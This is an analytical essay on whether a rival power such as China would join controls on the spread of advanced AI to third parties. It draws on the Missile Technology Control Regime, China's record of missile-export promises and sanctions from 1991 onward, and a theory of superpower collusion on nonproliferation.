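# Would a rival power join controls on the spread of advanced AI to third parties? Lessons from China and missile exports

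## How export controls among suppliers work, and how AI models spread

Supplier-side restraint is a decision by a state that could export a technology to withhold it from others. It achieves little if the buyer can turn to another supplier. The United States faced this problem with missiles around 1990. It could forbid American firms to sell them to Pakistan, but China could also make them and the United States had no authority over Chinese firms, so it asked China, a rival, to stop selling them.

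Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same question. American and Chinese companies both build powerful AI models, and either country's models can reach third parties, meaning states or non-state groups other than the two rivals. If one rival asked the other to keep its models from third parties, would the other agree, and why? The missile case offers more than three decades of evidence.

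### Regimes and treaties

Governments usually restrict exports by licence. A firm that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government, which considers the buyer and the likely use before approving or refusing. A supplier regime is a group of governments that agree on a common list and standards for these decisions, so that a buyer whom one member refuses cannot simply go to another. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries announced in April 1987 and which now has 35 members, does this for missiles. The Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists similar groups for nuclear goods, for chemical and biological materials, and for conventional arms.

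A treaty works differently from export controls among suppliers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, binds its parties in international law. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to help anyone else acquire them and to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Buyers and sellers both sign the treaty, and each can hold the other to its commitments.

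The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) contains only promises by sellers, and it describes itself as an "informal political understanding" with no legally binding obligations. It does not require its leading members to give up their own long-range missiles, and some have kept them, while most other countries have had to abandon theirs to join. The Congressional Research Service's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and ICOC* (2003) compares the regime with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which every party renounces chemical weapons. Pakistan complained to the United Nations in 1997 that the MTCR was a cartel.

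### The MTCR's rules

The regime's Guidelines set out how a government should judge an export, and its Annex lists the items they apply to. Category I of the Annex covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. It also covers their major subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets, and the facilities for producing them. Category II covers complete systems that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload, as well as less sensitive parts and materials, many of which have civilian uses.

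Sources differ slightly on why the threshold was set at a payload of 500 kg and a range of 300 km. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) quotes Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, who said that 500 kg was the mass of a fairly unsophisticated nuclear weapon and 300 km was the strategic distance in the most compact theatres where a war might turn nuclear. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) traces the range to the performance of the Soviet Scud missile. On either account, the threshold is based on quantities that engineers can measure or calculate.

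Under the MTCR Guidelines, governments apply a "strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, whatever the buyer's purpose, which means they refuse unless someone makes a compelling case. If they approve an export, the buyer's government must give a binding undertaking, and the exporting government takes responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose. The Guidelines prohibit outright only the export of Category I production facilities, which could turn a buyer into another supplier.

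Governments judge Category II items case by case, but they apply the presumption of denial to any item on the list if they conclude that the buyer means to use it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members added this clause in the early 1990s, after inspectors found that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological payloads. The clause made the regime stricter but less exact, because officials now had to judge buyers' intentions as well as payloads and ranges.

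Each member of the Missile Technology Control Regime writes the regime's control list into its own law and makes its own export decisions. No member can veto another's exports, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* points out. A "no-undercut" policy requires members to consult before selling an item that another member has refused to sell. The Congressional Research Service described this in 2003 as a duty to refuse as well, but the regime's own account mentions only consultation. The regime has no secretariat, and the French foreign ministry circulates its papers. It also has no common provision for verification, which means checking whether members keep their promises. Members with doubts about one another raise them bilaterally.

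The MTCR makes decisions by consensus, so one member can block the rest for reasons unrelated to missiles. Italy blocked India's entry in 2015 during a dispute over India's arrest of two Italian servicemen, and India did not join until June 2016. A powerful member that fails to win consensus can also act alone. After the United States failed to persuade the other members to loosen the rules on drones, it began in 2020 to treat some Category I drones, those slower than 800 km per hour, as Category II. It went further in September 2025, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that one American aim was to avoid ceding the market to Turkey and China.

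With such light tools, the regime has mostly delayed the spread of missiles, which is what restraint by suppliers can realistically be expected to achieve. Spector says its standards helped end the Condor II, a joint missile project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq, and programmes in Brazil and South Africa, but that outside events, such as changes of leadership and the collapse of the Soviet Union, also helped in almost every case. Alberque and Wright think that a state willing to bear the costs will probably get its missiles eventually.

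### Members, adherents and outsiders

Members take part in the regime's decisions, exchange information on licensing and suspicious purchases, and cooperate to stop particular shipments. In return, they must control exports of every item in the Annex and are expected to abide by consensus decisions. Membership does not entitle a country to another member's technology, according to MTCR's *Export Licenses*, though the Congressional Research Service recorded a worry in 2003 that a country might still gain access through its association with members. To join, a country must persuade every existing member that its export controls work in practice. There is no observer status for countries that fall short, according to MTCR's *Membership* page.

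A state that adheres to the regime promises to follow its guidelines without becoming a member. Since 2014, states have been able to adhere formally by writing to the French contact point and committing to the whole Annex, including later changes that others will write. Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia have done so. Formal adherents take on the same controls as members and gain recognition and some technical exchanges. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, lists Israel and three other states as having adhered less formally. China has promised several times to follow the Guidelines. It applied for membership in 2004 but has never been admitted.

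A country outside the regime has no obligations under it and no say in its decisions. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 still requires every UN member to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction, including missiles.

There is one precedent for a rival joining the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The Soviet Union pledged adherence in 1990, and Russia became a member in 1995, after the Soviet Union dissolved. Still, the Congressional Research Service noted that by 2003 Russia had faced repeated challenges over missile technology transfers that the MTCR did not permit.

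### The American sanctions law of 1990

The MTCR itself has no penalties. In November 1990, the United States created its own, introducing sanctions linkage, which makes a state's access to trade or technology depend on its export behaviour. The provision is now in the U.S. Code under *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*. It applies when the President determines that a foreign person or firm has knowingly traded in items on the MTCR list that contribute to missiles in a country that is not an "MTCR adherent".

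The penalty depends on the item. For a Category II item, the offender loses missile-related US government contracts and access to licensed American missile technology for two years. For a Category I item, it loses all US government contracts and all licences for items on the American munitions list for at least two years. If the transfer substantially contributed to a missile programme, the President must also ban imports of the offender's products for at least two years. The President can waive the sanctions after finding that a waiver is essential to national security.

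Members fare much better than outsiders under this law, and this is a more tangible benefit than anything the regime itself offers. Sanctions do not ordinarily apply to an export that the laws of an "MTCR adherent" authorise, or to one whose end user is in such a country. They also lapse if the adherent's government takes its own enforcement action and Washington is satisfied with it. A firm in a member state can therefore make a sale with its government's permission that a firm in an outside state would face penalties for making.

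U.S. law uses "adherent" differently from the regime. Under the definitions that accompany the U.S. Code's *Authority relating to MTCR adherents*, the term covers both full members and states that control missile exports under an understanding with the United States. Israel gained an exemption this way through its pledge. Congress narrowed this route in 1999. For understandings reached after 1 January 2000, a country must specifically agree not to make such transfers, or accept that the United States may still impose sanctions.

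Another definition affects China in particular. In most countries the sanctioned "person" is an individual, a firm or a state enterprise, but in a non-market economy the term also covers all government activity in missile production and government activity affecting electronics, space systems and military aircraft. A single company's sale could therefore expose whole sectors of the economy to sanctions.

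### How AI capability reaches others

A trained AI model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Governments are most concerned about frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. They can license the sale of chips and the deployment of models abroad much as they license other exports, but they have less control over the other ways advanced AI can spread.

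Publication is the most open way for an AI model to spread. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download, so a government has no buyer to vet or shipment to stop. It could require a licence before publication, but it cannot recall the copies afterwards. The American rule of January 2025 placed controls on model weights but left out open-weight models, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

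With API access, a customer uses the model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can refuse or close an account, so a government can require a licence for access. For years the US Commerce Department held that remote use of software was not an export. In June 2026 it departed from that view and required Anthropic, an American developer, to obtain a licence before any foreign person used its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and disabled the models for everyone.

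A developer can also license its model to a foreign company or install it on servers abroad. This route is the closest to a missile sale because a copy of the weights crosses a border to a known recipient, and the January 2025 rule treated it similarly. The rule required a licence to export closed weights trained with 10^26 or more computing operations to any destination, with a presumption of denial outside a list of favoured countries, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. It also covered some weights produced abroad with chips made using American technology, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. The rule only partly resembles Category I, because its threshold was based on the computing used in training rather than on capability, which is the basis of the missile threshold. The Commerce Department announced in May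 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the law firm Pillsbury found that it was still legally in effect a year later.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. The copier needs only a large number of answers, which it can collect through API access, so the original weights never leave the developer's servers. A government can license the access and forbid the copying, but the training takes place on the customer's own machines. Licensing does not cover theft of the weights, so governments can only punish it or require precautions against it. The 2025 rule, for example, set security conditions for storing advanced models in riskier destinations.

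Buyers use chips to train and run AI models, though chips carry no AI capability themselves. Governments can control chip exports because chips are physical goods, made by identifiable firms, that customs officers can inspect. Renting weakens this control because a company can use chips in another country without importing any. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, announced a rule to restrict such arrangements (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

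American licensing applies to some activity abroad that involves chips and other American technology, but it gives Washington no general power over what a Chinese developer publishes or sells. Washington would need China's restraint to limit the spread of Chinese models.

### Whom the controls are meant to deny

A state may use export controls to deny a technology to its rival, or it may want the rival's help in denying the technology to third parties. The November 2026 rule has the first aim. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) presents it as a restriction on China's access to advanced computing. Unlike such a rule, joint denial of third parties needs the rival's consent. It can also leave both rivals' own capabilities untouched, just as the MTCR leaves its nuclear-armed members free to build better missiles for themselves.

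A list of destinations may not show whether a control is meant to limit spread to third parties or to hold back a rival. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. All five are third parties, but the stated concern is diversion, and diversion to China has drawn the most attention. A government that pursues both aims is asking the rival it is trying to hold back to help it limit spread.

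It also matters whether the third party is a state. A state can sign an undertaking, allow inspection after delivery and suffer consequences if it cheats, and the MTCR's Guidelines depend on such assurances. But it may also be a friend of one of the rivals, as Pakistan was of China, and the rivals may then disagree about whether it is dangerous. An armed group can't offer assurances that a supplier would trust. After the attacks of September 2001, the MTCR's members widened their aims to cover such groups, and the Guidelines now require governments to weigh the risk of items reaching terrorists. Alberque and Wright counted 23 states with cruise missiles in 2021, but only one non-state group. To get and run an open-weight model, a group needs an internet connection and enough computing power.

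## What China promised and did on missile exports

Between 1991 and 2000, China promised the United States three times that it would limit its missile exports. Each time, the United States waived sanctions in return and later accused Chinese firms of new sales. China wrote export controls into its own law in 2002 and applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but was not admitted.

Almost all the public evidence about the sales comes from American intelligence reports, sanctions notices and statements to Congress. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015) compiles these into the fullest chronology. China has denied breaking its promises and has at times refused to discuss the details. The number of American sanctions is an imperfect measure of how often China broke its promises. Some of the sanctions laws cover chemicals, conventional weapons or goods on no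 control list, so the United States could sanction a firm for a sale that broke no promise about missiles. In other cases the United States found that firms had sold missiles or parts but waived the sanctions.

| Date | What China promised | What the United States gave | What followed, by the American account |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991, in writing February 1992 | To follow the MTCR's guidelines and parameters | Waiver of the June 1991 sanctions | M-11 missiles and parts to Pakistan, 1992–93 |
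| October 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kg over 300 km | Waiver of the August 1993 sanctions | Missile parts and technology to Pakistan and Iran |
| November 2000 | Not to help any country develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and to publish a control list | Waiver of sanctions for past transfers, and a restart of satellite licensing | Parts for Pakistan's Shaheen missiles, 2001 |
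| August 2002 | Licensing rules and a control list in Chinese law | No waiver | Missile-related goods to Iran, Pakistan, North Korea and Syria, increasingly from private firms |

### The DF-3 sale to Saudi Arabia

One of the best-documented sales came before any of these promises. China's sale of 36 DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia became public in 1988. The missiles had a range of about 2,500 km, more than eight times the MTCR's threshold. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons, described the deal in testimony to a congressional commission. Poly Technologies, a company set up in 1984 by a state investment corporation and a department of the Chinese military, negotiated the sale. China also helped build two missile bases south of Riyadh and sent military personnel to help run them.

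China used the DF-3 to carry nuclear warheads, and the missile was too inaccurate to be of much use with conventional ones. The version it sold to Saudi Arabia reportedly carried a conventional payload. No country had sold missiles of this range to the Middle East before. But China had made no commitments to the MTCR, which was then a year old, and the United States had no missile sanctions law until 1990.

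### The M-11 and the first promise

The next dispute concerned two shorter-range missiles, the M-9 and the M-11, which China had developed for export. Syria was the expected buyer of the M-9 and Pakistan of the M-11. On 25 June 1991 the United States sanctioned two Chinese state companies for supplying Pakistan with Category II items, the MTCR's class of parts and dual-use goods. The companies were China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation, which sells missiles abroad for other state firms, and China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which launches satellites.

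China gave its first promise five months later, when Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing in November 1991. Chinese officials said that China would abide by the MTCR, and they confirmed this in writing in February 1992. Baker said that China was willing to accept the regime's guidelines and parameters, and that Chinese officials had said this "would cover what we refer to as the M-9, M-11 missiles" (quoted in Wolfsthal 1994, *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*). In exchange, the United States waived the June sanctions on 23 March 1992.

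China maintained that the M-11 fell outside the limits because its reported range was 280 km with an 800 kg payload, just short of the 300 km threshold. The United States replied that a missile flies farther with a lighter load, so the M-11 would pass 300 km if it carried 500 kg. The two governments could therefore endorse the same limits and still disagree about the missile that had caused the dispute.

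In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory. China walked out of talks on limiting arms sales to the Middle East. According to Kan, it delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan in November, although Washington did not formally determine until 2000 that China had transferred complete missiles. Wolfsthal thought China might have used the M-11 transfer to press the United States to cancel the fighter sale. Kan thinks China had probably planned the delivery earlier, and two months would have been a short time to arrange it.

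It is less clear whether the M-9 sale went through. *Bridging the gap* (Huang 2012), a study of Chinese export controls, lists M-9 missiles among the transfers to Syria. But Kan's account of Syria, which covers mostly later years, mentions only equipment and technology.

### The joint statement of October 1994

The United States imposed sanctions again on 24 August 1993, after finding that Chinese organisations had sent M-11 parts to Pakistan. It penalised the whole Ministry of Aerospace Industry and ten related bodies. Because the finding covered only parts, it applied the lighter two-year penalty for Category II items.

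China denied any breach and refused to discuss its dealings with Pakistan unless the United States reversed the F-16 sale. It said the sale broke a 1982 American commitment to gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan.

Negotiations began only in September 1994 and ended within weeks. In a joint statement on 4 October, China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. In exchange, the United States waived the 1993 sanctions.

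American negotiators meant the words "inherently capable" to settle the argument over the M-11. According to the U.S. State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), a missile falls under the ban if it can generate enough energy to carry 500 kg over 300 km, whatever range and payload its maker has demonstrated or advertised. By American figures, the M-11 met that test. The promise was also stricter than the MTCR's rule, because it banned such exports outright, while MTCR members apply only a strong presumption against them.

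The two sides described the agreement differently. Secretary of State Warren Christopher called the ban "global and verifiable". Scherr (1994) wrote in *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*, an American government news report, that it also covered components, but the State Department's own description mentions only missiles. The Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, spoke of better relations with the United States and of world peace. Wolfsthal reported that neither Qian nor his aides mentioned the M-11, and that American officials privately worried about the omission.

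### Guidelines without the Annex

The 1994 statement left open the question of missile parts. A government that accepts the MTCR's Guidelines but not its Annex has agreed to export rules without agreeing which gyroscopes, alloys or propellants they cover. The United States had asked China to accept both documents, but in 1994 it left that request for later talks.

American officials then gave conflicting accounts of what China had accepted. In a 1996 fact sheet, the State Department said that China had committed itself to controls consistent with the Guidelines and the Annex. But the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported in September 2000 that the department had told Congress China had agreed to the Guidelines but not the Annex. Kan, who records both statements, adds that it was unclear whether China accepted the 1993 revision, which extended the Guidelines to missiles intended for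 chemical and biological weapons.

Whether China had accepted the Annex affected what counted as a breach. The CIA told Congress that Chinese organisations had increased their help to Pakistan's missile programme in the first half of 1999. It also said that Chinese firms had supplied missile-related items, raw materials or assistance to countries including Iran, North Korea and Libya. If China had never accepted the Annex, shipments of parts could defeat the purpose of its promises without violating any list it had endorsed.

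A white paper on arms control from China's State Council Information Office (1995) devoted a section to China's "strict control" over transfers of sensitive materials and military equipment. When President Bill Clinton visited Beijing in June 1998, China declined to join the MTCR but said it was studying the idea. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Analysis of Missile Control Agreement between China and the U.S* (2007) records that China also agreed in 1998 not to transfer whole missile systems, but that agreement again left out parts.

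### The promise of November 2000

China's third promise did cover parts. On 21 November 2000 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China had "no intention to assist, in any way, any country" in developing ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The statement defined these by the MTCR's thresholds, a payload of at least 500 kg and a range of at least 300 km. Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000) reprints the full text. China also promised to publish a control list that included dual-use items, and every Chinese firm or individual would need a licence to export anything on it. If the buyer's country was developing nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, China would take special care even with unlisted items.

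In exchange, the United States waived sanctions for past Chinese transfers to Pakistan and Iran and resumed processing licences for American companies to launch satellites on Chinese rockets. The State Department had determined that in these transfers Chinese organisations supplied Pakistan with Category I items, the class that includes complete missiles, and supplied parts to both countries. It still sanctioned the Pakistani and Iranian recipients, but the new sanctions had little economic effect because of earlier measures against both countries.

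The new promise went further than the 1994 one because it covered help of every kind, including technology and advice. But it was narrower in that it applied only to ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, which left out cruise missiles and drones. It did not mention the MTCR. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman, Zhang Yuanyuan, saw no "rush" to join a regime that others had drawn up without China.

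Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, said there would be no leakage if China applied its rules. He also said the waiver did not cover future transfers.

### The sanctions of September 2001

Within months, the United States accused a Chinese firm of new sales. In early 2001, a Chinese company reportedly sent 12 shipments of components to Pakistan for its Shaheen-1 and Shaheen-2 missiles. The United States had protested by July, and on 1 September it imposed two years of sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for selling Category II items to Pakistan.

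These sanctions covered the Chinese government's space activities as well as the company, because American law defines a sanctioned "person" broadly in a non-market economy. The State Department also counted satellites as MTCR items because they contain listed parts, so the sanctions for one company's sale stopped American satellite exports to all of China.

Part of the dispute was over whether China's promise covered contracts signed before November 2000. In February 2002 the American national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said that China should stop exempting them. The published Chinese statement contains no such exemption. That same month an unnamed Chinese foreign ministry official complained to the Associated Press that American arms sales to Taiwan were "also a kind of proliferation".

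### The regulations of August 2002

China published its missile export regulations and control list on 25 August 2002, 21 months after promising them and two months before a summit between the Chinese and American presidents. The regulations require exporters to register and to apply to the trade ministry for a licence, with documents about the sale. The ministry has 45 days to review the application and can consult the foreign ministry and the military. Sales that significantly affect national security or the public interest go to the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. After approval, customs officers inspect the goods and check the licence before export.

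Under a catch-all provision, officials can also control items that are not on the list, and they can halt an export if they see a risk of proliferation. Huang judged the rules relatively comprehensive and in some areas stricter than the MTCR's. Separate arms export regulations, which China issued in 1997, cover complete missiles and dual-use items for military use.

Huang and Kan disagree about how China's rules treat the most dangerous exports. Huang says the regulations follow the MTCR's presumption of denial, since they require specific approval and a licence for each export. Kan says they state no such presumption. Kan's reading is more convincing, because a rule that firms must ask for permission does not require officials to refuse permission. Chinese law therefore left the government free to approve a sale that MTCR members would normally reject.

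The regulations largely settled the argument over the Annex, because China now had a control list modelled on it. In a December 2003 white paper, China said the two lists were almost the same. Later disputes were mostly about enforcement.

The United States welcomed the regulations but kept the 2001 sanctions in place, and it soon imposed more. In May 2003 it sanctioned NORINCO, a large state arms company, over missile technology for Iran. In August it found that NORINCO had contributed substantially to missile proliferation in an unnamed country, and new sanctions took effect in September. By one estimate, the resulting import ban could have affected $12 billion of Chinese goods. The Bush administration banned imports from NORINCO and waived the rest of the ban, at first temporarily and then permanently in 2007.

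### The application of 2004

Mariusz Handzlik, the Polish ambassador who chaired the MTCR in 2002–03, invited China to take part in the regime. In 2004 China's disarmament ambassador, Hu Xiaodi, replied with a formal letter. According to Huang, Hu wrote that China was ready to consider applying, although Huang and others treat the letter as the application itself.

The members needed consensus to admit China, and several, most notably the United States, objected. They doubted that China was willing and able to enforce its new laws. The United States sanctioned Chinese firms five times in 2004 over sales related to missiles and other weapons. Two of the five came in September, just before the members met in Seoul in October.

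Shortly before the meeting, Zaborsky argued in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* that membership would reinforce the recent improvements in China's controls, while exclusion would encourage China to keep selling. The MTCR had also relaxed its standards for other countries, including Russia and Ukraine. Sceptics feared that China would interpret the rules narrowly and, because the MTCR decides by consensus, obstruct tighter ones.

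Kan records further objections to admitting China that had less to do with its exports. Membership would have shielded China from some American sanctions, given it access to shared intelligence and loosened controls on missile technology going to China. The founding members had set out to keep missile technology from communist countries as well as from countries seeking nuclear weapons. China was therefore one of the regime's original targets, and some members might have objected to having it as a partner even if it had enforced its export controls perfectly.

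The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the equivalent body for nuclear exports, made the opposite choice and admitted China in May 2004 with American support. Three weeks earlier, China had signed a contract to build a reactor in Pakistan, which the group's rules would have prohibited once China was a member. Zaborsky favoured admitting China to the MTCR, but thought the episode suggested that China would look for similar loopholes in the missile rules.

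Huang found Chinese officials frustrated that the MTCR's members had not reciprocated what they saw as a gesture of goodwill. Chinese policymakers admitted privately that enforcement at home was a problem. The failed bid to join the MTCR also made them reluctant to apply to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods.

### From complete missiles to parts and materials

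China's missile trade shifted over these years from complete missiles towards dual-use goods. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) reports that, according to official American sources, the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in transfers of complete missile systems. Companies and individuals based in China still supply goods that missile programmes can use. According to the Wisconsin Project, state firms sold missiles in the 1980s and early 1990s, while nominally private traders now sell dual-use materials and technology, some of them just below the thresholds for controls.

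State firms also changed how they dealt with export controls. By 2006 several of the sanctioned companies were seeking American training on them. NORINCO and the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation set up internal compliance programmes, and in December 2008 their presidents signed statements promising to observe export controls.

The best-known private supplier is Li Fangwei, a trader also known as Karl Lee, whose main company was in Dalian. The United States sanctioned Li or his companies 14 times between 2004 and 2014 over missile proliferation in Iran. In April 2014 it unsealed a criminal indictment, blacklisted eight front companies and offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. China had not arrested Li, although foreign reporters had managed to contact him.

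Selling missile components, machinery and advice can matter more in the long run than selling finished missiles, because the buyer may learn to make its own instead of having to return to the supplier for more. Kan reports that Chinese firms helped Pakistan move towards serial production of short-range solid-fuel missiles and supported its work on medium-range ones.

China may also not have stopped selling complete missiles entirely. The Wisconsin Project notes reports that Saudi Arabia received DF-21 medium-range missiles from China in 2007, though China has not confirmed the transfer. In 2019 private analysts identified a Saudi plant for solid-fuel missile engines that may have had Chinese help. The Chinese state would have had to be involved in either the transfer or the help, and either would be hard to reconcile with its promise of November 2000.

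That promise did not cover some other sales by state firms. Drones are not ballistic missiles, and Chinese state companies have exported armed drones that meet or nearly meet the Category I threshold. In 2011 a state-owned company sold North Korea six heavy vehicles as lumber transporters, and North Korea converted them into mobile missile launchers.

### Who answers for a private exporter

American sanctions notices usually name Chinese "entities", a word that covers both ministries and small traders. When a reporter asked Boucher in November 2000 whether the Chinese government had known about the sales, he called it a hard question. Intelligence officials later gave mixed answers. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, said in 2002 that firms sometimes acted on their own but that the government condoned some of their activities. In 2004 the head of the Defense Intelligence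 Agency said that firms had acted without the government's knowledge "in some cases", which implied that it had known in others.

China's 2002 regulations made the government's responsibility clearer for exports of listed goods. If a firm ships a listed item, either the government licensed the sale and is responsible for that decision, or the firm broke Chinese law and the government is responsible for investigating and punishing it. Responsibility is harder to assign for unlisted goods, because a firm may not need a licence unless officials know or suspect that the buyer will use the goods in a missile.

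Huang argues that enforcement was poor because practice lags behind declared policy in most countries and China's system was younger than those of MTCR members. That explanation was more persuasive in 2012 than it is now, when the regulations are 24 years old. Vann Van Diepen, a former American nonproliferation official, told *Politico* in 2017 that China had never devoted the effort or resources needed to stop the trade, and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice".

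### The record since 2019

The State Department reports to Congress each year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control commitments. In 2019 it said that Chinese entities had continued to supply MTCR-controlled items to missile programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. Its *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) said that American officials had raised a number of cases with Beijing in 2022 and that most remained unresolved.

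The Congressional Research Service notes that the next two editions do not address Chinese missile transfers. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers conduct in 2024, still lists the MTCR among its subjects. Chinese suppliers remained active, according to a separate State Department report, which says that Chinese firms and individuals worked in 2023 and 2024 to supply technology for weapons of mass destruction and missiles to programmes in North Korea, Iran and Pakistan. In September 2024 the department also sanctioned a Chinese organisation for helping Pakistan obtain equipment for testing large rocket motors.

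Iran has been the main concern since then. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned six companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Covert Iranian UAV Procurement Network* describes them as front companies that bought drone components for two Iranian firms, which also supply Iran's ballistic missile programme.

Sanctions in April 2025 targeted a network that, the Jerusalem Post reported, had shipped sodium perchlorate from China to Iran. Manufacturers need this chemical to make ammonium perchlorate, a solid rocket fuel ingredient that the MTCR controls. A supplier can thus help a missile programme by selling a precursor instead of the controlled material itself. In May 2025 the United States sanctioned four Chinese individuals and six companies based in China for helping Iran to make critical missile materials domestically.

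China has answered mostly with general statements of support for arms control. In 2023 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, promised that China would cooperate to preserve and strengthen existing nonproliferation institutions. China published a new white paper on arms control in November 2025. According to *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang 2026), the white paper also reaffirmed China's policy of keeping its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires.

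Sanctions became more frequent after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In April the State Department called entities in China Iran's primary source for a range of equipment, goods and technology for its ballistic missile programme. Iran Watch's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) reproduces the department's 8 May announcement of further sanctions. It singles out Chinese firms for providing satellite imagery for Iranian strikes on American forces, and says other targets helped Iran obtain weapons and missile materials. In June, Reuters (2026) reported sanctions on nine people and companies in China and Hong Kong for supplying weapons to Iran's military more generally.

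These measures are better evidence that Iran buys military goods in China than that China has broken its missile promises. Some have nothing to do with missiles, and the measures also serve American aims in the war. *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (Shalal, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was using sanctions to isolate Iran and force it to negotiate.

The US sanctions of 29 September 2026 show how Iran does some of its buying in China. *Treasury Sanctions 10 Targets Over Iran Weapons Procurement Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) names a representative of Iran's defence ministry in Beijing who had arranged purchases of finished weapons and dual-use components in China. It also names an Iranian company that had supplied electronics to the group responsible for Iran's solid-fuel missiles. The United States had earlier sanctioned Iran's defence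 attaché in Beijing for coordinating similar purchases, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Missile & Military Supply Network*. Both officials worked in Beijing, so China could have expelled them without tracing any shipments.

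## The view that a rival will join because it fears the same third parties

Governments sometimes withhold a technology because they fear the buyer. If two rivals fear the same buyers, each has its own reason to hold back, and neither needs to pay or threaten the other. They don't need to be on good terms either. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, while each kept thousands of nuclear warheads for use against the other.

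If this view is right, China's record on missiles is easy to explain, because China did not much fear the countries that bought them. AI could turn out differently, because a terrorist group with a powerful model might threaten Beijing as much as Washington.

### The theory of superpower collusion

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman developed the idea into a theory in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They combine two accounts of the nuclear treaty, arguing that neither is enough on its own. The first describes a grand bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons give up the option of building them in return for benefits. The second describes a cartel, in which the strongest nuclear powers force other states to go without them.

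Coe and Vaynman first ask why a superpower would mind if its own ally built a nuclear bomb, even though the bomb would add to the alliance's strength and complicate the enemy's plans. They argue that the spread of nuclear weapons had disrupted both superpowers' alliances early on. An ally with nuclear weapons depended less on its protector and could more easily defy it. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme until 1959. China tested a bomb in 1964, and by 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their common border.

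Neither superpower could stop the spread by itself. To press a determined government, a superpower has to cut off aid, impose sanctions or risk an alliance. If the United States had done this alone, the Soviet Union could have sheltered the target, or let its own allies arm while America's went without. The superpowers therefore colluded partly to share the burden and partly "to avoid exploitation by the other" (the paper, quoted by the historian Thomas Maddux in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68*, 2017).

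Even together, the superpowers could not have coerced everyone. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Enforcement was practical only if most countries gave up the bomb willingly, leaving just a few holdouts to coerce. The treaty offered those willing countries peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Hal Brands, another of the reviewers, points to a further inducement in the theory: a country will more readily forgo nuclear weapons if it expects the great powers to stop its neighbours from getting them. Coercing the holdouts therefore also reassures the countries that complied willingly that they did not make a mistake.

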